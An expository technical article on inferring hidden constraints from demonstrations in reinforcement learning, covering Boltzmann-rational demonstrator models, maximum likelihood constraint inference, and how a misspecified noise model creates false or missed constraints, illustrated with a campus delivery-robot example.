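# Inferring constraints from demonstrations when the model of the demonstrator's noise is wrong

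## Learning what is forbidden from permitted behavior alone

Constraint inference is a branch of machine learning in which a program works out from recorded behavior which rules the people or machines were following. The usual aim is a robot that follows the same rules without anyone having to write them down. For example, a delivery robot might work on a campus where four buildings enclose a courtyard. Its designers have recordings of twenty people walking from the east door to the west door, and nobody crosses the courtyard. Crossing may be forbidden, it may be allowed but unattractive because the ground is deep gravel, or people may cross every day at hours when the camera was off. The robot must decide whether it may cross, but no recording shows a crossing labeled as a violation.

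The twenty walkers are the *demonstrators*, and recordings like theirs are *positive data*, which contain only examples of permitted behavior. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried a small version of the problem with 16 volunteers, who walked to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. They gave their program the walks, mapped onto one-foot squares, but no information about the obstacle. The program correctly inferred that something blocked the middle of the space, but it also wrongly marked three squares as off limits.

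### Rewards, policies and constraints

The standard description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the courtyard, the states could be paving squares, the actions could be steps in each direction, and the reward could be −1 for every ten seconds of walking.

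A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of behavior. Its total reward is R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less unless γ = 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

A *hard constraint* is a set of states, actions or features that may never occur. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h. On a particular road the law may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular engine may be unable to accelerate beyond 4 m/s². They count both limits as constraints, so "forbidden" in this literature includes the physically impossible as well as the prohibited. A *soft constraint* assigns a cost to some behavior and limits the total. A soft rule about the courtyard,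 for example, would let people cut a corner occasionally. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the limit as a threshold that the expected cost must stay below. The constraint becomes hard when the threshold equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, which is usually zero. The limit can also be replaced by a penalty that subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward.

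*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the older project, infers a reward function from behavior. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) infers constraints instead, and usually takes the reward, called the *nominal reward*, as known. Liu and colleagues explain that this is because many different combinations of reward and constraint account for the same demonstrations. For example, people might avoid an area because it is gravel or because it is forbidden. The nominal reward can be a generic guess, such as "minimize time to the goal", or it can come from earlier behavior. Scobee and Sastry first recorded people walking through the space without the obstacle and inferred a reward from those walks. Fixing the nominal reward means assuming how much gravel matters to the demonstrator. The learner can allow for gravel's slowness if the designers have included it in that reward, but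 otherwise it cannot distinguish dislike from prohibition.

### Why permitted examples are not enough

Even with the reward fixed, examples of permitted behavior rule out only the constraints that a demonstrator broke. "Forbid everything unseen" and "forbid nothing" both fit the twenty recordings. If the courtyard has thirty paving squares that nobody stepped on, any subset of them could be the constraint, which gives over a billion candidates. Scobee and Sastry found that if their own method may choose any set of state-action pairs as the constraint, its best answer is always to forbid every pair missing from the demonstrations.

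The classic result on this difficulty comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 study of language learning. Gold's learner receives an endless stream of sentences from an unknown language, in any order, with every sentence appearing at least once. It guesses the language after each sentence, and it succeeds if from some point on its guess is right and never changes. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson 2004) sets out the core of the argument. The candidates include an endless chain of languages, each containing all the sentences of the one before and some new ones, together with a large language made up of all the sentences in the chain. The learner receives sentences from the first language until it settles on that language, then sentences from the second until it settles on that one, and so on. If it keeps moving up the chain, it has received a valid stream for the large language without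 ever settling. If it stops at some point, it could go on receiving sentences from some language forever while guessing wrongly. No strategy can therefore learn every candidate. Labeled examples remove much of the difficulty. According to Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner told which strings are in the language and which are not can learn the large class of context-sensitive languages, but even the much simpler class of regular languages cannot be learned from positive examples alone.

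The proof doesn't depend on what a sentence is, so it applies equally to sets of permitted walks. But it requires infinitely many candidates, so it doesn't cover a courtyard with finitely many squares. There, a learner that treated every unseen square as forbidden would eventually be right, because every permitted square would eventually appear. A robot only gets a finite recording, however, and Johnson gives a simpler argument that applies to finite recordings. If two candidates overlap and the first *n* examples all come from the overlap, the learner will make the same guess after *n* examples whichever candidate is true. For example, "crossing is permitted" and "crossing is forbidden" both allow every walk around the edge, so a recording of only those walks can't show which is true.

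These arguments work because an adversary may choose the stream of examples and withhold a permitted sentence for as long as it takes to mislead the learner. Clark and Lappin (2009), in *Another look at indirect negative evidence*, ask what happens without the adversary. A child hears "I am" and "he is" thousands of times and never hears "he am". To conclude that "he am" is ungrammatical, the child must first infer from its absence in the sample that it has low probability, and then infer from its low probability that it is ungrammatical. The first inference holds if the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and weaker conditions also suffice. The second does not follow from random sampling. A string that is missing from *n* examples probably has a probability below about 1/*n*, but a grammatical string can be rarer than that. The second inference therefore requires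 a lower bound on how often a permitted string would appear.

*Language Learning from Stochastic Input* describes a scheme that can learn, with probability one, any family of languages for which a program can decide membership, if it has independent samples and a way to compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language.

Work on classification has reached a similar conclusion. The learner sees random examples from inside an unknown region and must draw its boundary. Some assumptions about the region's shape are enough on their own. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, describe a cautious strategy that accepts only points lying in every candidate region consistent with the examples. It works if the region is a rectangle whose sides run north-south and east-west. The learner then draws the smallest such rectangle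 around the data. (If people walked around all four sides of a courtyard, this rule would classify the courtyard as permitted even if it was forbidden, because the rule assumes a rectangle.) But Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, note that almost no interesting class can be learned from permitted examples alone, not even the regions on one side of a straight line. They therefore give the learner samples from a reference distribution, which roughly describes where both permitted and forbidden examples would fall. Any region that is rare under the reference must also be rare in reality. With these samples, every class of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's flexibility, becomes learnable.

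### Boltzmann rationality as the missing assumption

For constraint inference, the reference has to be what the demonstrators would have done had nothing been forbidden. Predicting that requires both the nominal reward and a *behavioral model*, a rule for what behavior a given reward and set of constraints would produce. The simplest such rule is perfect optimization, under which every walker takes the best permitted route. Real people do not optimize perfectly, and a single suboptimal walk would contradict the rule. The usual choice is therefore *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its value. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning.

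A *rationality parameter*, β (beta), sets how strongly value influences choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how varying β from zero to infinity moves the model from completely random choice to deterministic optimal choice. Suppose there are only two routes, crossing the courtyard in 40 seconds or walking around it in 60. If the reward is −1 for every ten seconds, the routes have rewards of −4 and −6. With β = 1, the odds in favor of crossing are e² to 1, so about 88% of unconstrained walkers would cross. With β = 0, half would cross, and with β = 5, only about one in 22,000 would walk around.

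Under this model, the absence of a behavior can be evidence that it is forbidden. At β = 1, the chance that twenty independent walkers all go around a courtyard they are free to cross is less than one in a billion billion, so a prohibition is a far better explanation. If gravel makes the crossing take 100 seconds, the same model predicts that only 1.8% of walkers will cross, and the chance that none of twenty do is 70%, so the recordings are little evidence of a rule. A full method compares many possible constraints by how probable each makes the demonstrations, but it always relies on this kind of evidence.

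None of this addresses the third explanation, that the camera ran at the wrong hours. The calculation assumes that the twenty recorded walkers are a fair sample of all walkers, and we can't use the model of how people choose routes to justify that assumption.

### Three forms of the model

"Boltzmann rationality" is a loose name. Three different models go by it or close to it, and they do not always agree.

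The first form applies the noise to whole trajectories. The probability of a permitted trajectory is proportional to exp(βR), where R is its total reward, and a forbidden trajectory has probability zero. Scobee and Sastry use this form. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human behavior for robotics, calls it the Boltzmann model and tries to improve on it. It comes from the *maximum-entropy method* of IRL, which assumes that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward and that behavior is otherwise as random as possible. The form suits constraint inference unusually well. Imposing a constraint removes the forbidden trajectories and scales up the probabilities of all the others by the same factor, so the demonstrations are exactly a sample from the unconstrained distribution with the forbidden part removed. The scaling also makes a permitted trajectory's unconstrained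 probability a lower bound on its probability under the constraint, which is the kind of bound that the second inference about "he am" requires.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the exponential form holds only in deterministic environments, where the current state and action determine the next state. On icy paving, one walker may slip while another who made the same choices does not. The trajectory without the slip has the higher reward, so the formula alone would make it more probable, as if the walker had chosen not to slip.

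A second form attaches the noise to single actions. The probability of action *a* in state *s* is proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), where Q\* is the expected total reward of taking *a* now and acting optimally afterwards. Because Q\* averages over chance events, this form also works when outcomes are random, as on ice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the name Boltzmann rationality only for this form. Oddly, the demonstrator in this model can err at every step but evaluates each action as if it would make no errors afterwards.

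The third form is *maximum causal entropy*, in which the policy maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for the entropy of the demonstrator's choice at each step. Entropy is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the options. The word "causal" distinguishes this form from the first. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the environment, which the demonstrator does not control, and that causal entropy leaves this part out. The action probabilities are again exponential in value, but the value of a state is now (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), where the sum is over the available actions, instead of the value of the best action. A state with several good options is therefore worth more than a state with one. When nothing in the environment is random, this model is identical to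 the trajectory model, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes for a finite horizon without discounting.

The choice among the three models can matter even without ice. Suppose the path into the courtyard forks at a fountain, so that there are two ways across and one way around, all equally long. The trajectory model and maximum causal entropy both give each route probability one third, so two thirds of walkers cross. In the action model, walkers first choose between crossing and going around, which have equal Q\*, so half of them cross. With the same reward and β, the probability that twenty walkers all go around is about one in a million under the action model and one in 3.5 billion under the other two.

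### When the assumed model is not the true one

*Misspecification* is a difference between the behavioral model the learner assumes and the process that produced the data. Skalse and Abate formalize this for rewards by defining a behavioral model as a function from reward functions to policies. If the demonstrator's behavior comes from *g* and the learner interprets it with *f*, then *f* is misspecified when the two functions differ. For constraints, the functions must also take the set of constraints in force as an input. Skalse and Abate regard all the common models as misspecified for humans, since each is far simpler than human behavior.

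A learner can make two kinds of mistakes about constraints. A *false constraint* is permitted behavior that it concludes is forbidden, such as crossing an open courtyard, which the delivery robot would then go around for years. A *missed constraint* is forbidden behavior that it concludes is permitted, which would lead the robot to cross ground that everyone else had deliberately avoided.

Neither error requires a misspecified model. In a simulation by Scobee and Sastry, artificial agents crossed a grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, following the model that the learner assumed. One of the true constraints banned diagonal steps up and to the left. The learner missed it because agents heading right would rarely take such a step even if it were allowed, so its absence was unsurprising. A misspecified model adds another kind of error, in which the learner miscalculates how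 surprising an absence is. If the courtyard is the quicker route and the learner sets β too high for these walkers, it will expect more crossings than an open courtyard would produce, and will overestimate how strongly their absence suggests a ban.

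## The case for assuming a noisily rational demonstrator

A learner can list candidate constraints without a model of noise. In 2018 Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay published a method that generates trajectories with higher rewards than the demonstrated ones. If a better trajectory existed and nobody took it, a hidden constraint probably lies somewhere along it. Scobee and Sastry built on this reasoning but pointed out that it gives no principled way to rank the candidates. If nobody stepped on either of two paving squares, both are candidates, but the lack of footprints is much stronger evidence of a constraint on a square that most people would otherwise cross than on one that hardly anyone would. Boltzmann rationality makes a ranking possible because it gives the probability that an unconstrained walker would have crossed each square.

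### Why the probabilities are exponential

The exponential formula can be justified by the principle of maximum entropy, without believing that people choose at random. The principle is to choose the most random distribution consistent with what one knows. Suppose the learner knows the demonstrators' averages for some features of a walk, such as its duration, and let f(ξ) be those features for trajectory ξ. The learner then chooses the probabilities P(ξ) that maximize the entropy −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ). The probabilities must sum to one, reproduce the observed averages, and be zero for forbidden trajectories. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, solve this with Lagrange multipliers, extra variables that enforce the conditions. For each permitted trajectory they obtain −log P(ξ) − 1 + λ + w·f(ξ) = 0, so P(ξ) is proportional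 to exp(w·f(ξ)). The multipliers w act as the weights of a reward function. Any other distribution that meets the conditions would be less random, so using it would mean assuming more about the demonstrators.

In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) interpret the randomness as the learner's uncertainty about the demonstrator's reward. They also think the framework may suit human demonstrators especially well, because people tend to act suboptimally.

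The derivation has a gap when the aim is to infer constraints. It uses the data to determine the weights w, which also sets the rationality parameter β, since doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. Constraint inference instead starts from a given reward. Scobee and Sastry omit β from their formulas by assuming that this reward has the right scale. That was reasonable for their walking volunteers, because they had fitted the reward to real walks. But if a designer simply chooses a reward of −1 for every ten seconds, maximum entropy doesn't justify the size of that number.

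### From probabilities to the likeliest constraint

With the reward fixed, the probability of a trajectory under a constraint set C is

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C permits ξ, and 0 otherwise.

The *partition function* Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over all the trajectories that C permits, up to some maximum length. It makes the probabilities add up to one. If the N demonstrations are independent, the probability of the whole data set D is the product

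P(D | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N,

or zero if C forbids even one of them. Scobee and Sastry assume that all constraint sets are equally probable beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the most probable set is then the one that maximizes P(D | C).

The numerator doesn't depend on C, so the learner only has to make Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding any demonstration. Z(C) equals the unconstrained partition function multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would produce a trajectory that C forbids. The most likely constraint set is therefore the one with the largest p among those that allow every demonstration.

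In the courtyard example with β = 1, crossing contributes exp(−4) ≈ 0.0183 to the partition function and walking around contributes exp(−6) ≈ 0.0025. A ban on crossing reduces the total from 0.0208 to 0.0025, which makes each walk around the edge 8.4 times as probable. If the courtyard is gravel, the same ban makes each walk only 1.8% more probable.

In this calculation, the demonstrations can only rule out candidate constraints. The ranking of the remaining candidates depends entirely on the nominal reward and the noise model.

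### Stopping before everything is forbidden

Forbidding more trajectories can only reduce Z(C), so an unrestricted search ends by banning everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry discuss several ways to avoid this, such as restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints or penalizing large constraint sets. The penalty alone leaves too many combinations to check, since a 9-by-9 grid has more than 10²⁴ possible sets of forbidden squares.

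Their own solution is a greedy algorithm that adds one simple constraint at a time. Each candidate bans a single state, action or feature. The algorithm simulates what demonstrators would do under the constraints found so far, and calculates what share of their trajectories would touch each candidate at least once. It discards the candidates that any demonstration touched, adds the remaining candidate with the largest share, and recalculates.

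This is a version of the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a fixed number of sets to cover as much as possible. Finding the best answer is NP-hard, but after *i* steps, the constraints chosen greedily remove at least 1 − ((*i* − 1)/*i*)^*i* of the probability that the best *i* constraints would remove. That is 75% for two constraints, about 70% for three, and never less than 63%. The theorem guarantees how much expected behavior the chosen constraints remove, but not that they are the true constraints.

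The algorithm also needs a rule for when to stop. Scobee and Sastry use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how badly one distribution predicts another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(ξ) log (P(ξ) / Q(ξ)).

Here P is the distribution of trajectories in the recordings and Q is the learner's prediction. The divergence is zero if the two match. The algorithm stops when the best remaining candidate would reduce the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold. They prefer this to a threshold on the likelihood because the likelihood of a data set depends on how many demonstrations it contains. A candidate that would remove a share p of the currently expected trajectories reduces the divergence by −log(1 − p), so a threshold of 0.1 admits only candidates with a share above about 9.5%. The ban on crossing the courtyard passes with a share of 88%, but if there is gravel, its share is 1.8% and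 it fails.

Scobee and Sastry see an advantage in comparing state, action and feature constraints on a single scale. Stocking and colleagues are more cautious and recommend candidates of roughly equal size. More trajectories pass through a large region than a small one, so a large region can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's suboptimal behavior.

### The grid and the sixteen volunteers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on simulated agents crossing a 9-by-9 grid from left to right. The agents could move in eight directions, and their reward was the negative of the distance traveled. Some squares also produced features labeled "green" or "blue". The learner received 100 demonstrations, all of which followed the noise model it assumed. With a threshold of 0.1, it found constraints on a feature, an action and states, and the agents had been subject to all of them.

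The ban it missed, on diagonal steps up and to the left, doesn't matter much for a robot with the same destination, which has no reason to take such a step either. But a robot that had to reach the top-left corner would break the rule at once.

They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten runs for each setting. The false positive rate, the share of selected constraints that were not real, fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the learner's constraints were false even though its predictions fitted the recordings very closely, so a close fit is weak evidence that the constraints are correct.

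The results were less accurate in the test with 16 volunteers. The learner selected only some of the squares that the obstacle covered, although these were enough to make walks through the others improbable. It also selected three squares that the obstacle did not cover. A lower threshold would have added the missing squares, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it could also have added more false ones. Although the conditions were favorable, with a single obstacle and a reward fitted to the same space, the learner did locate the obstacle.

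Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their formula is exact only in deterministic environments and that every demonstration must respect the constraint. If one of the twenty walkers takes a shortcut across the courtyard, the likelihood of a ban drops to zero, even though the other nineteen went around.

### Random outcomes

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to environments with chance events, using the maximum causal entropy model. Someone walking on an icy path beside a pond can't guarantee that they won't slip into the water. The paper therefore uses *chance constraints*, which permit an action only if the probability that it leads directly to a dangerous state *x* is at most ψ(*x*). If ψ(*x*) is zero, no risk is allowed, and if it is one, there is no constraint.

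The value of the starting state now replaces the partition function. It falls when a constraint removes good options, and the most likely constraint is the one that lowers it most while still permitting every demonstration. McPherson and colleagues prove that a single backward pass, from the last time step to the first, can calculate this change for every candidate constraint at once. The amount of computation grows with the number of states and actions at the same rate as in the deterministic method.

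They also show how to estimate the demonstrators' tolerance for risk, ψ(*x*). A stricter ψ(*x*) never makes the demonstrations less likely unless it excludes one of them, so the learner picks the strictest value that the demonstrations allow. This is the largest chance of entering *x* that any demonstrator accepted, subject to a lower limit that ensures every state has a permitted action. If the demonstrators could have accepted more risk but never had a reason to, the estimate will be too strict, which is a milder form of the preference for forbidding whatever nobody did.

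McPherson and colleagues fixed ψ at 0.25 and generated 100 demonstrations on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random wrong direction. The first three constraints the algorithm added raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains leveled off after the fourth. The first five were real. The sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, while the algorithm still had not found real constraints farther out. McPherson and colleagues write that the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by the fifth step, but this can only apply to the part of the grid that the demonstrators had reason to visit.

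Their simulated demonstrators again followed the learner's noise model. For human experts, they suggest that a model of how people misjudge or avoid risk might be more accurate, and that future algorithms should be robust to such biases or use them.

### Continuous movement and neural networks

To apply the method to continuous motion, Stocking and colleagues divided a pendulum's possible angles and speeds into cells and simulated how each push would move it from one cell to another. The learner ranked 100 candidate constraint regions. With suitable settings, the true region was among the five most likely after nine demonstrations. The demonstrators were numerical optimizers set to minimize torque, so they did not follow the learner's noise model. The result is therefore modest evidence that the ranking can tolerate some misspecification. Stocking and colleagues hope that doctors will eventually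 use the method to find which joint positions a patient with back pain avoids when standing up. In a simplified simulation of that movement, the two top-ranked regions closely matched the true one after five demonstrations.

Cells become impractical for a robot whose state has dozens of dimensions. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of candidates with a neural network, ζ(s, a), whose output is near 1 if it classifies an action as permitted and near 0 if it classifies it as forbidden. For a trajectory τ, ζ(τ) is the product of the outputs at every step. They put this product into the likelihood in place of the yes-or-no test for forbidden trajectories, and trained the network by following the gradient

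∇L = (average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the learner's own trajectories).

The learner generates its own trajectories with a policy that it trains to earn the nominal reward, with some randomness, under the constraints found so far. The first term raises ζ where the experts went, and the second lowers it where the learner's policy goes. The terms cancel where both go equally often. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it. A policy trained only on the reward takes the short bridge and the experts take the long one, so the network learns to forbid the short bridge. The learner then retrains its policy and compares again. A further term in the objective pushes ζ toward 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

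When the experts and the policy visit the same states, the two terms push the network's output in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues note that this can slow training and cause the network to classify safe states as forbidden.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In one, the agent should drive laps around a track, but it can get more reward by stepping back and forth on a single rewarded tile. The other two use the robots HalfCheetah and Ant, which move backward more easily than forward but are not allowed to go back past a certain line. Ant's state has 113 dimensions. In all three environments, the method matched the expert's performance, as did a variant of GAIL, a well-known imitation method, that they adapted to use the nominal reward.

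The two methods gave different results when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from Ant to other agents, a simple robot that moves in circles and an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the constraints from their own method let the new agents perform at expert level. With those from the GAIL variant, the agents broke no rules but earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraints, probably because the learned constraints forbade too much.

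Inferred constraints can also transfer to new environments better than penalties added to the reward. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a route worth 10 passes through a state that the expert avoids by taking a detour worth 9. A ban on the state explains this choice, and so does a penalty of slightly more than 1. If the detour is worth a little less in a new environment, an agent with the penalty will go through the state, but an agent with the ban will still avoid it.

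Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their formula, like Scobee and Sastry's, holds only in deterministic environments, and that they consider only hard constraints.

### From a ranking to a probability

The likeliest constraint may still be improbable, so a robot also needs to know how much to trust it. In the simplest case there is at most one constraint. Let q be the probability that it exists before the learner sees any data, and let p again be the chance that an unconstrained demonstrator would violate it. After N demonstrations without a violation, Bayes' rule gives

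P(constraint exists) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^N).

Stocking and colleagues propose this calculation, though their published formula has a minus sign where there should be a plus. If the prior probability of a ban on crossing the courtyard is 10%, three walks around the edge raise it to 98.5%. If there is gravel, twenty walks raise it only to about 14%. The formula treats p as known, so the accuracy of the answer depends on the noise model that supplied p.

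*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) estimates a probability distribution over whole sets of constraints. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the learner repeatedly proposes a constraint set and a penalty for violating it, then calculates how likely the demonstrations would be under the causal entropy model. It can learn from fragments of trajectories and use its remaining uncertainty to select the next demonstrations. The sampling works mainly in environments with a limited number of separate states. A 2023 method, also described by Liu and colleagues, approximates the distribution with a neural network, which makes continuous environments manageable.

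When safety matters, it may be better to infer a constraint that is too strict than one that is too loose. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method in which the user chooses a confidence level and the learner returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, instead have users sort demonstrations into groups and rank the groups, so the learner does not have to compute a new policy at every step. Their method no longer learns from positive data alone, since the ranking can reflect how badly the demonstrations violate the constraints.

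### Use in 2025 and 2026

The maximum-entropy approach remained in use through 2026 in teaching and research. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* teaches students a derivation of the exponential distribution much like the one above. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) combines the causal entropy objective with Q-learning, a standard way to estimate the value of actions, and aims to avoid giving high probability to trajectories unlike the demonstrations. *ILCL* (2025), which infers rules about the order of events, uses Anwar and colleagues' method as a baseline. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) learns its constraint by training a classifier to distinguish states the experts visit from states the learned policy visits, which is similar to the comparison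 in Anwar and colleagues' gradient.

Shah and colleagues apply the greedy search, almost unchanged, to demonstrators with different preferences. They tested it on 20 trajectories from two simulated experts, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. The learner correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but it also forbade ordinary squares that neither expert had visited. On a small grid, its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for maximum likelihood constraint inference and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. Modeling the preferences separately probably explains little of that advantage, because in another test a version with just one preference did nearly as well as the full method.

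Shah and colleagues call the choice of threshold arguably the most critical step, and report suggested values in the literature from 0.01 to 2. With a threshold of 0.01, the original method accepts a constraint that would affect 1% of expected trajectories, while with a threshold of 2 it requires one that would affect 86%.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) object that methods such as Anwar and colleagues' usually have to let a robot explore, and perhaps break the rules it is trying to learn, and that few of these methods can guarantee accurate constraints. They mainly compare their own method with one from 2024 that learns from fixed recordings, some of which may contain violations. Their method returns to the idea that Chou helped develop in 2018. It uses a learned model of the robot's movements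 to generate better trajectories near the demonstrated ones, and treats these as evidence of what is forbidden. Instead of Boltzmann noise, Zhang and colleagues assume that no small permitted change would have improved a demonstration, but people who wander or hesitate violate that assumption too.

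## How a wrong noise model creates false constraints and hides real ones

When the environment is deterministic, whether Scobee and Sastry's algorithm accepts a candidate constraint depends on p, the share of trajectories that touch the candidate under the learner's model, and q, the actual share of the demonstrator's trajectories that touch it. As before, a ban reduces the KL divergence by −ln(1 − p), so with a threshold of 0.1 the algorithm can accept the candidate only if p is above about 9.5% and no demonstration touches it. If the N demonstrations are independent, they all avoid the candidate with probability (1 − q)^N. If they all do, the ban makes the data set 1/(1 − p)^N times as probable.

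The algorithm computes p from the noise model but never estimates q. If the model is right and nothing else is forbidden, p equals q and the rule works well. The probability that a permitted candidate with p above 9.5% appears in none of N demonstrations is then below e^(−0.1N), which is 37% for ten demonstrations and one in 22,000 for a hundred. This helps explain why more demonstrations reduced the false positives in Scobee and Sastry's simulation, where the agents followed the learner's model.

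Small samples can produce false constraints even when the noise model is right. Suppose a room has ten squares, and 10% of people step on each one. After 16 independent walks, each square still has a 19% chance of being untouched, so on average about two of the ten will look forbidden. The three false squares in the test with 16 volunteers are therefore not evidence that the noise model was wrong.

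A wrong model makes false constraints likely when p is large and q is small, and it causes the algorithm to miss real constraints when p is too small. The recordings do little to correct the model, because the algorithm uses them only to rule out candidate constraints. How often people took each route doesn't affect how it ranks the remaining candidates. Suppose the model predicts that 88% of walkers will cross the courtyard, but only one in 1,000 recorded walkers does. That one crossing rules out a ban on the courtyard. The other 999 walks are overwhelming evidence against the 88% prediction, but the algorithm still uses the same model to rank every other candidate.

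A designer could check for this by comparing p with the observed share for each candidate. Stocking and colleagues made such a comparison in simulation, where they knew the true constraint, to judge how well their grid approximated a pendulum's motion. On real recordings, the check would reveal a bad model for places that people visit, but not for places that nobody visits, because a ban and a bad model would both explain the absence.

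### Demonstrators who value things differently

The resulting error can be large when the demonstrator is myopic. Suppose there are three permitted routes to the west door. The gate gives a reward of −1 immediately and 3 two steps later, the colonnade gives 1 immediately, and the service path gives 0. The learner and the demonstrator both have β = 3. The learner doesn't discount later rewards, but the demonstrator halves a reward's value for every step of delay, so the gate is worth −1 + 3 × 0.25 = −0.25 to the demonstrator.

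| Route | Value assumed by the learner | Share the learner expects | Value to the demonstrator | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 2 | 95.0% | −0.25 | 2.2% |
| Colonnade | 1 | 4.7% | 1 | 93.2% |
| Service path | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 4.6% |

The probability that ten demonstrations all avoid the gate is (1 − 0.022)^10, or 80%. When they do, adding a ban on the gate reduces the KL divergence by 3.0, thirty times the threshold, and makes the demonstrations about 10^13 times as probable under the learner's model. A learner that initially gave the ban a 10% chance would then put the chance that the gate is open below one in a trillion. With the correct model of the demonstrator's discounting, the same demonstrations would have raised the probability of a ban from 10% to only 12%.

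The false constraint also makes the model look accurate. With the gate banned, the learner predicts that 95% of trips will use the colonnade and 5% the service path, which is exactly how the demonstrator divides the trips that avoid the gate. No other candidate passes the threshold, so the algorithm stops with one false constraint.

The problem gets worse when the demonstrator chooses more carefully. If both parties have β = 6, the demonstrator uses the gate only about once in 1,800 trips. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model before reward inference fails.

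A learner can make the same mistake without any noise model. The method of Zhang and colleagues assumes that the expert's trajectory was the best one allowed. It relies on a lemma that if an alternative to a short stretch of the demonstration, followed by the best permitted continuation, earns more than the expert did, at least one step of that alternative must be forbidden. Otherwise the expert could have done better by taking it. If the expert halves the value of delayed rewards, a learner using this method wrongly concludes that the gate is forbidden after seeing a single trip through the colonnade.

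Zhang and colleagues guard against short-sightedness in the learner by adding an estimate of future reward to each stretch, so that an alternative doesn't look good merely because its drawbacks come later. This doesn't correct for short-sightedness in the expert. They use the lemma as a soft criterion for selecting training examples and don't expect its assumptions to hold exactly.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how imperfect demonstrations can lead to a misplaced constraint. A related method in the same paper had to locate a wall from one expert trajectory, given the form of the constraint but not the wall's position. The true position was −3. The method put the wall at −2.98 for the simulated robot HalfCheetah, but at −2.05 for the robot Ant, which would forbid almost a full unit of permitted space. The researchers note that the Ant demonstrations also departed further from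 the mathematical conditions for optimality.

Differences among demonstrators can have a similar effect. Shah and colleagues observe that existing methods typically assume all experts have the same objectives. Suppose half the walkers want to pass the café and half want to pass the library. Each group values its own route at 4 and the other group's at 0, and both value a middle path at 3. A learner that averages their preferences gives the two outer routes a value of 2 and the middle path 3. With β = 3, it expects 91% of walkers to take the middle path, but only 4.7% do. There is a 62% chance that ten recordings contain no one on the middle path, in which case the learner wrongly infers that the path is forbidden.

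### The wrong amount of noise

An error in β alone can create false constraints. Suppose three permitted routes are worth 2, 1 and 0. The walkers have β = 5, so 99.3% of them take the best route. The learner assumes β = 0.5 and expects only 51% to take it, with 31% on the middle route and 19% on the worst. There is a 93% chance that ten recordings will all show the best route. In that case, the algorithm bans the middle route, recalculates, and bans the worst one too. Together the two bans make the recordings about 900 times as probable under the learner's model.

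An error of this size is easy to make. If β = 5 is right for a reward of −1 per second and the designer writes −1 for every ten seconds without changing β, every difference in value shrinks tenfold, which has the same effect as setting β to 0.5.

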